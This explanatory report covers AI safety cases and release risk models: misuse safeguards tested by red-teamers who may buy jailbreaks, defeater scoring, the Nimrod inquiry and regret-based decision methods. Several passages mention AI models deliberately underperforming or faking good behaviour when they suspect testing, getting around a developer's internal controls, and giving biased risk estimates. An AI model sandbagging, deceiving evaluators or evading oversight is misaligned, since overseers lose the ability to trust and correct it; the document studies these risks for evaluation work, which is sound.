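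The template is largely outdated for the most capable models. It suggests drawing tasks from Cybench, which the best models have since solved completely. Goemans and colleagues also considered it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could deliberately underperform. Developers need to revisit that judgement because models now often suspect they are being tested. The argument may still work for smaller models.

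### The case for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer whose model could give dangerous help. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a limit. The case covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and assumes that safeguards protect the public by slowing these novices down.

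First, experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need the AI to answer. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many they obtain and how long it takes. The red-teamers receive bonuses for succeeding, own no shares in the company and can buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could. The developer adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received instead of banning their accounts, and bases the penalty on a separate test of how long it takes to open a new account.

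A formula turns the results into an estimate of harm:

Annual harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage per success. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. If r is the number of answers an attacker needs, Q is the number they can use per day, and E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for all of them, then:

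p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

Novices take longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up before then. The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded model and subtracts the harm that would occur without any model.

Suppose 100 novices a year attempt a destructive cyberattack. Of those who finish, 10% succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage. Without AI, an attempt takes 12 months, and only 2% of novices would keep going that long. With an unprotected model, it takes six months, and 40% would finish. Safeguards add three months, and 10% would keep going for all nine. Expected annual losses are then $2 million without the model, $40 million with the unprotected model and $10 million with the safeguarded one. The safeguarded model adds $8 million, which is under a limit of $10 million. The table shows how far each input could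 move before the developer should no longer release the model.

| Input | Estimate | Added losses exceed $10 million if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time the safeguards add | 3 months | Below about 2.6 months, if 15% would work for eight months |
| Novices willing to work for nine months | 10% | Above 12% |
| Attempts per year, with or without the model | 100 | Above 125 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | Above $12.5 million |
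| Additional attempts that the release inspires | 0 | Above 20 |
| Novices willing to work for 12 months without AI | 2% | No value would do this |

The red-team result can easily reverse the decision, but so can inputs that red teams don't measure, such as AI's effect on the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues assume there is no such effect, but it mattered a great deal in Righetti's model. An evaluator who has already measured the time delay well might therefore do better to study novices' motives and persistence. Changing the estimate of harm without AI can't raise the added losses above the limit, because even a baseline of zero would leave them at exactly $10 million. Which safeguard caused the delay doesn't matter either, as long as the total delay is right.

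Safeguards can also fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to carry out an attack. The developer in their example promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month of identifying it, so it would have up to two months to notice the jailbreak. This promise would be useless against an attack that takes only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

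In the safety case, Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why the model won't behave better in tests than in use. The first, that models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably, is now weaker. The second is that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm. This reason doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so the case can still rest on it.

Developers can deal with uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs, but caution compounds, as uncertainty does, when the inputs are multiplied. If five inputs are each 1.5 times too high, the final estimate is about 7.6 times too high. A cautious estimate below the limit is good evidence for release, but one above it may only mean that the developer was too cautious, which Clymer and colleagues compare to "crying wolf".

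### Which doubts to investigate first

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend appointing challengers to look for defeaters, first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside it. They compare this to a trial, in which the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident.

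The challengers may find more doubts than the developer can investigate before its decision. Barrett and colleagues would start with any that affect the logic of the argument, followed by those that would require the largest changes to the system or the case. They rank the rest by a score:

Score = (probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

Developers can also give the three terms different weights. In the example, one doubt about the seven-day shutdown plan is that new attacks can go unnoticed for weeks, which scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. Another is that executives might resist taking the model offline, which scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The first doubt scores higher, so the developer should look into it first.

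The formula favours doubts that are likely to be justified, which makes sense if the aim is to find fatal problems early. But because it adds probability and impact, a doubt that is 90% likely to be justified but has no effect on confidence would score 1.5 if it took the same effort as the first doubt. The score also doesn't account for the decision. Refuting both doubts would raise confidence in the shutdown plan from 17% to about 28%, which might still be far too low to justify a release.

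Value of information gives a better ranking when the developer can estimate the costs. Suppose the developer is 80% confident in its case for monitoring, and a single doubt accounts for the other 20%. If the doubt is justified, the developer can switch to verified access and pay $70 million instead of $115 million. Settling the doubt is therefore worth up to 0.2 × $45 million, or $9 million. If verified access cost $120 million, settling the doubt would be worth nothing, because the developer would choose monitoring whether or not the doubt was justified.

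The probabilities are hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues tried estimating them with 50 simulated experts, all copies of the now outdated GPT-4o-mini in different roles, which revised their answers over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, their probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. When asked about eight defeaters from the inability template, the simulated experts rated seven 62% to 73% likely to be justified. They rated the eighth, that a model could hide its abilities despite fine-tuning, 19% likely. Repeating the exercise ten times gave similar answers, but copies of one model can agree and still be wrong. The seven higher estimates are also so close together that they are little help in deciding which doubt to address first.

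### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

The aircraft had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had produced it between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the inquiry's report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, includes these findings:

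- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many there were.
- The fire hazard from the hot pipe, Hazard H73, was one of those left both open and unclassified. The project team later rated it "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.
- The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

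The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The manufacturer installed the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, so much of the record provided no evidence about the most likely source of the fire. H73 would pass the four-question audit described earlier, because a correct rating could have led the ministry to change the aircraft or how it was flown. The safety case made H73 easy to miss by listing it among hazards that mattered much less.

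In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, adds that very few people at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. He criticises military safety cases in general for being too long and obscurely worded, and for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

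Defenders of safety cases reply that these are failures of practice. Haddon-Cave largely agrees. He calls safety cases "invaluable" and recommends that the ministry keep them, but make them shorter, write them in-house and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wants to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors stop assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, similarly argue that a safety case should show that "the risks are controlled", identify where controls are inadequate, and focus on decisions about which risks to accept and where to spend money.

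Their reply is reasonable, but the same problems had appeared elsewhere. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that safety cases were bureaucratic, that companies left them to outside consultants and that auditors checked paperwork instead of practice. If different industries keep misusing a method in the same way, the cause is probably more than a few careless people. A company that needs an approved document has a reason to produce one that is long, reassuring and hard to challenge. But we can't tell from one disaster how many accidents safety cases have prevented.

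Barrett and colleagues recommend visual summaries for executives who lack technical training, but Kelly warns that complex, colourful diagrams of an argument can make authors and readers overconfident. A simple diagram that marks the unresolved doubts might satisfy both recommendations, but an executive should still read the evidence behind the one or two claims the decision depends on.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

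In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

A safety case that supports use by staff can't support release without new evidence, because the two decisions need different arguments. When only staff can use a model, jailbreaks by criminals matter little, but the model itself might get around the company's controls. After release, millions of strangers can search for weaknesses in the safeguards.

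Some of the rules behind these decisions are public. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company may not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. It covers released models and, for the risk that a model will evade oversight, some models that OpenAI uses only internally.

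Both documents predate the November announcement. An outside reader can learn from them who is responsible and which capabilities trigger action, but not how a particular review went. To judge a safety case, the reader would need its subclaims, the main test results, the doubts management accepted and the result that would have stopped the release. OpenAI could publish most of this without revealing how to defeat its safeguards. For example, it could state how many hours of red-team work it required and how many the red team needed, while keeping the successful methods secret.

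### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with little time should begin with the decision and then look for the few claims that could reverse it:

1. What exactly does the safety case permit, and which other options did the developer compare?
2. If the main claim uses a word such as "unacceptable", what amount of harm or which event does it refer to?
3. Which subclaims would change the decision if they were false, and how wrong would each have to be?
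4. Which subclaims depend on the same test, team or assumption?
5. What result would have led the developer to refuse, and did it write this down before testing?
6. Who looked for defeaters, and would they have lost anything by finding one?
7. Which doubts are still open, who accepted them, and did that person read the evidence?
8. What would make the developer reopen the case after release, and could it notice and respond before serious harm occurred?

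## Deciding when probabilities are disputed or opponents adapt

A safety case can answer all of these questions well and still lead to the wrong release decision if the risk model behind it is wrong. Value-of-information figures are calculated from the same model, so they contain the same errors. They also require a single set of probabilities, which the people involved may not agree on, and usually assume that attackers won't change their plans in response to the decision.

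### What the model leaves out

In the earlier release decision, the developer can release its model as it is (A), add safeguards (B) or withhold it (C). With a 30% chance of the high misuse loss, B has the lowest expected total, at $81.6 million a year, and removing all the uncertainty would be worth $34.6 million a year.

Suppose the developer has overlooked the possibility that a hostile state could send the released model millions of innocent-looking questions and train a copy on the answers. This has a 5% chance of happening, would cause a loss of 2,000, and wouldn't be stopped by the safeguards. Including it adds 100 to the expected totals for A and B, so C, at 150, becomes the best choice. Finding out in advance whether a state will make a copy is then worth about 65, because 95% of the time the developer could choose B instead of C. In the original analysis, this research had no value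 and the upper limit for all research was 34.6, because that limit covers only the uncertainties included in the model.

A confident starting probability can have a similar effect. If the developer puts the chance of the high loss at 2% instead of 30%, A looks best and the value of perfect information falls to 3.8. The value of the one-month study falls from 7.28 to zero, because even a warning would raise the chance of the high loss only to about 7.5%, below the 16.7% at which the safeguards become worthwhile. If 30% was the right figure, the developer has made a bad choice and sees no reason to check it.

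It helps to treat the probability itself as uncertain. If a critic estimates 58% and the developer finds that as credible as its own 2%, the average is 30% and the study is again worth 7.28. Past outcomes can't show which estimate is right for catastrophes that haven't happened. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that the outcomes needed to validate a threat model are the ones it is meant to help people avoid.

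### Comparing several models

Jackson and colleagues recommend maintaining several risk models with different structures, known as an ensemble, and comparing their results. Similar results deserve more confidence, and when results differ, the analyst can look for the assumption that causes the difference. When choosing between mitigations, agreement on their ranking may matter more than agreement on total damage.

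Suppose that, in the earlier decision with five release options, a step-by-step attack model estimates the added losses at $40 million a year and a Bayesian network estimates them at $140 million. Account monitoring has the lowest total cost under both estimates, so the developer doesn't need to know which is more accurate.

But two models can rank mitigations the same way by harm prevented and still lead to different decisions. If the Bayesian network gave $240 million, verified access would still prevent the most losses in both models, followed by monitoring and then better refusals. Monitoring would have the lowest total cost in the first model, at $31 million, but verified access would have the lowest in the second, at $84 million. The analyst can then treat which model is right as another unknown. If both are equally credible, learning which is right is worth up to $13.5 million.

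Weather forecasters combine models by Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. AI risk models have little track record of predictions on which to base such weights. The analyst can instead calculate how much weight a model would need to change the choice. Here, monitoring remains the best option unless the model that predicts higher losses gets more than 55% of the weight.

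Agreement between models is weak evidence if they share a mistake. For example, all nine of SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so their agreement can't support that assumption. Jackson and colleagues suggest that modelling teams could share standard components, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. This would save work and make results easier to compare, but any technique missing from the catalogue could then be missing from every model.

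### Robust decision making and regret

Sometimes the parties can't agree on the probabilities, or even on what belongs in the model, a situation known as deep uncertainty. Researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, developed robust decision making for these cases. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning around a best estimate of the future. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes it as using computers to make better decisions instead of better predictions. The analyst starts with a proposed strategy, tests it in many plausible futures, and looks for the conditions under which it does badly.

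In the release decision, the analyst could vary the probability of the high loss from 0.05 to 0.6 and the share of losses that the safeguards stop from 30% to 90%. On an even grid of these values, B is the best option in about 72% of cases, A in 25% and C in 2%. These percentages are shares of the grid, and would be probabilities only if every point were equally likely. The grid is useful because it shows when B is not the best option. A is better when the expected loss is small or the safeguards are weak, and C is better only when the expected loss is large and the safeguards are weak. The developer could therefore release with safeguards, track both quantities, and decide in advance at what values it would withdraw the model.

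To choose a single option, the analyst can use minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best option in that future. The table keeps the safeguards at their average strength, so only the probability of the high loss is in dispute.

| Option | Expected total if the probability is 0.05 | Regret | Expected total if the probability is 0.6 | Regret | Largest regret |
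|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 0 | 188 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| B | 53.6 | 19.6 | 115.2 | 0 | 19.6 |
| C | 150 | 116 | 150 | 34.8 | 116 |

The developer chooses B, which is never more than 19.6 worse than the best option. People who put the probability at 0.05 and people who put it at 0.6 can both accept this choice without settling their disagreement.

However, they do have to agree on the range. If everyone thought the probability was at most 0.28, A would have the smallest maximum regret. For two options whose costs change linearly with the probability, as A's and B's do here, minimax regret gives the same answer as minimising expected cost at the middle of the range. So someone who wants the safeguards removed only has to argue that the top of the range is too high.

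A more cautious rule, max-min, is to choose the option with the best worst case. If the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the highest expected totals are 300 for A, 160 for B and 150 for C, so this rule selects C. Compared with B, withholding the model (C) would lower the total by 10 in the worst case and raise it by 102 in the best. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that combine the climate and the economy, finds that the max-min choice is often too conservative. Minimax regret still selects B over the full range of probabilities.

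An analyst can also use probabilities where people agree on them and regret where they don't. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain parameters within each climate model, then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the different model structures. The table above takes a similar approach, averaging over the strength of the safeguards.

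These methods have had few applications to AI policy so far. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, uses robust decision making to study automation policy in thousands of possible futures, looking for ways to maintain growth while limiting inequality. British officials have stress-tested policies against scenarios from the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a similar approach that covers far fewer futures. Neither concerns the release of a particular model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety frameworks need this kind of test because they include too little guidance on what to do when prevention fails. The paper proposes an institution for comparing plans but doesn't do the calculations for any release.

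An AI developer that already has a Monte Carlo model could calculate regret with little extra programming. The LessWrong forum post *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* points to existing software for this, including the EMA Workbench. Agreeing on the options, the ranges and a common unit for costs and harm is harder. The common unit is necessary because regret is a difference between totals.

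### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Deep uncertainty may shrink with time, but waiting has its own risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations.

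Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why the evidence comes slowly. Tests before release don't reliably predict what happens in use. Developers keep much of what they know private, and the cost of training a leading model prevents most outsiders from replicating the work. The best systems improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Their report covers evidence published before December 2025, so two months after its release it already lacked coverage of Claude Mythos Preview.

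Waiting can prevent a government from regulating the wrong thing. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, and these rules may miss models improved this way. *Radical Optionality* describes a broader historical argument that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept countries from replacing more polluting energy and so caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

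The argument for acting early is that the evidence may arrive too late to use. The UN's scientific panel on AI made this point in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments to adopt expensive measures only after a harmful incident or a near miss. If they are right, waiting for evidence partly means waiting for harm. In 2025, several developers added safeguards against biological weapons before the Active Site laboratory trial had reported any results, because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices.

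Much of the disagreement depends on what people can undo later. Suppose a regulator faces the release decision in each of two years and will learn the size of the misuse loss after the first. In the first year, it can either wait and let the developer release the model without safeguards, or require safeguards and keep the weights private. In the second year, it chooses the best remaining option. The table shows the expected total over both years.

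| What nobody can undo | Wait a year | Require safeguards now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 163 | 140.6 |
| The rule | 163 | 163.2 |
| The release | 208 | 140.6 |
| Both | 208 | 163.2 |

If the regulator can change the rule later, acting now is better than waiting by 22.4. If the rule is permanent, that advantage disappears, because the regulator can't drop the safeguards if the loss turns out to be small or withdraw the model if the loss turns out to be large. If the developer publishes the weights during the first year, acting now is better even with a permanent rule, because nobody can recall the weights.

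A regulator could therefore act early but give the rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone makes the case for renewing it. This works only if better evidence arrives. Some early measures, such as the incident reporting and disclosure requirements that Bengio and colleagues describe in several countries, serve mainly to produce that evidence. If such a measure revealed the misuse loss after six months instead of twelve, the expected total for acting now with a reversible rule would fall from 140.6 to 129.3, so the measure would be worth up to 11.3 even if it prevented no harm directly.

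### When attackers read the analysis

Criminal groups can change their methods in response to a published threat model. In the earlier example, monitoring catches 80% of the break-ins by groups that send the AI model many requests and 20% of those by careful groups. With an even mix of the two, monitoring has a total cost of $55 million a year, compared with $70 million for verified access. Now suppose the developer publishes a threat model explaining that monitoring looks for heavy use. If four-fifths of the high-volume groups become careful, the total cost of monitoring rises to $74.2 million and verified access becomes the better choice. The developer's logs, though accurate, covered groups that didn't yet know how the monitoring worked.

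Being careful also limits what the attackers can do. If the groups that slow down manage only half as many additional break-ins, monitoring costs $61.4 million and is still the better option. Analysts should therefore estimate how attackers would respond to each option before comparing the options. If a safeguard works only while it is secret, analysts should count its benefits only for as long as it is likely to stay secret.

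Most AI risk models are snapshots that leave out such responses. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding time steps and reactions, or using agent-based models, in which simulated attackers and defenders respond to each other. Both approaches need many more parameters. The alternative is to keep the model simple and revise it often. Most workshop participants wanted to revise models after substantive changes, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. They worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

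A detailed threat model can also help attackers directly. A useful analysis identifies the steps that hold attackers back and the conditions under which each safeguard fails, and a criminal group could use both. Leaving out technical instructions doesn't remove this problem, because the sensitivity analysis alone may show attackers where to concentrate their effort.

Publishing the analysis therefore has its own costs and benefits. Suppose outside reviewers have a 5% chance of finding an error whose correction would save $30 million. The expected benefit of publishing the full analysis is then $1.5 million, so publishing is worthwhile if it leads to fewer than three additional break-ins at $500,000 each. Details that attackers can already find in a security textbook will lead to very few additional break-ins, so the developer should count only the risk that publication adds to what is already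 public.

Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the main findings while trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and parameter values. They thought that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and apply to fewer situations. For example, the developer could tell the public that its choice depends on how many groups are careful, and tell only the regulator how often monitoring catches them.

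The main drawback of withholding the numbers is that most readers can't check them. A company can also cite security to hide an embarrassing assumption, and each additional trusted reader makes a leak more likely. Small firms may not qualify for access even though they are the ones under attack. An independent reviewer with full access could at least state publicly whether the hidden values support the decision.

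Companies may also fear lawsuits if they disclose a danger before they have a way to reduce it. Participants suggested legally protecting disclosures made in good faith and having a neutral organisation receive them. They based this on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a response to companies' reluctance to share data with regulators. The protection would have to be narrow, or a developer could report a danger mainly to avoid liability for ignoring it.

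### When the developer chooses the assumptions

Developers usually know the most about their own models, but they also gain the most from a favourable result. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. A developer can get the answer it wants without falsifying anything. Suppose the expected misuse loss is the product of four inputs and the developer sets each one 20% too low. The total for open release (A) then falls from 104 to 42.6, so it looks better than release with safeguards (B), which totals 57. Each input may still be well within the range that experts consider plausible.

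Simulated experts could make this harder to detect. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems supply the estimates for a risk model of similar AI systems. More capable systems might recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers. A developer could also try different prompts or models until the estimates suited it.

One remedy is for the developer to record, before a red-team test, the ranges it assumes, its decision rule and the results that would change its choice. It could still revise an assumption later, but it would have to publish the reason and show what the old assumption would have implied. Jackson and colleagues expect that thresholds fixed in advance will require simpler, more repeatable models. But a simple model may miss a new danger, and a developer punished for every revision may keep using an assumption it knows is out of date.

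Mengesha proposes a public version of this, called a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in a standard format, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and it could restrict access to sensitive plans.

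The registry is also meant to help organisations cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Knowing how others plan to respond might make each organisation more willing to act.

To discourage empty promises, companies could post bonds they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. Good plans could earn them easier regulation or access to public computing resources. But a bond also gives a company a reason to choose a trigger it will never reach, so someone would have to judge the triggers as well as enforce them. Mengesha acknowledges other problems. Writing usable triggers and keeping the indicators current takes continuing investment, and a false alarm damages trust and creates pressure to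 relax the standard. Companies also resist firm commitments because vagueness helps them negotiate with regulators and competitors.

Another remedy is for a separate team to build its own risk model. Jackson and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers produce the baseline model and outside evaluators test, challenge or extend it with their own information. An organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit that developer, and assigning evaluators at random would make it harder for developers to pick friendly ones.

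The second model can be useful without being very accurate. The choice between A and B changes at an expected misuse loss of about 67. If the developer estimates 42.6 and the outside team estimates 104, they can look for the inputs that put them on opposite sides of 67 and ignore the rest. If the outside team estimates 60 instead, the developer may have been too optimistic, but its choice between A and B doesn't change.

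Independent modelling is expensive because few people understand both AI and the relevant threat, and a second team competes for the same experts. The outside team also needs access to private evidence, and it may have its own incentives, such as being hired again or attracting attention with an alarming result. Some workshop participants wanted an international body to combine several independent models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. They also noted that governments have pressured that panel through its consensus process, and that its published findings have tended to understate the pace of climate change. An AI panel would face similar pressure from governments and the companies whose AI systems it assessed.
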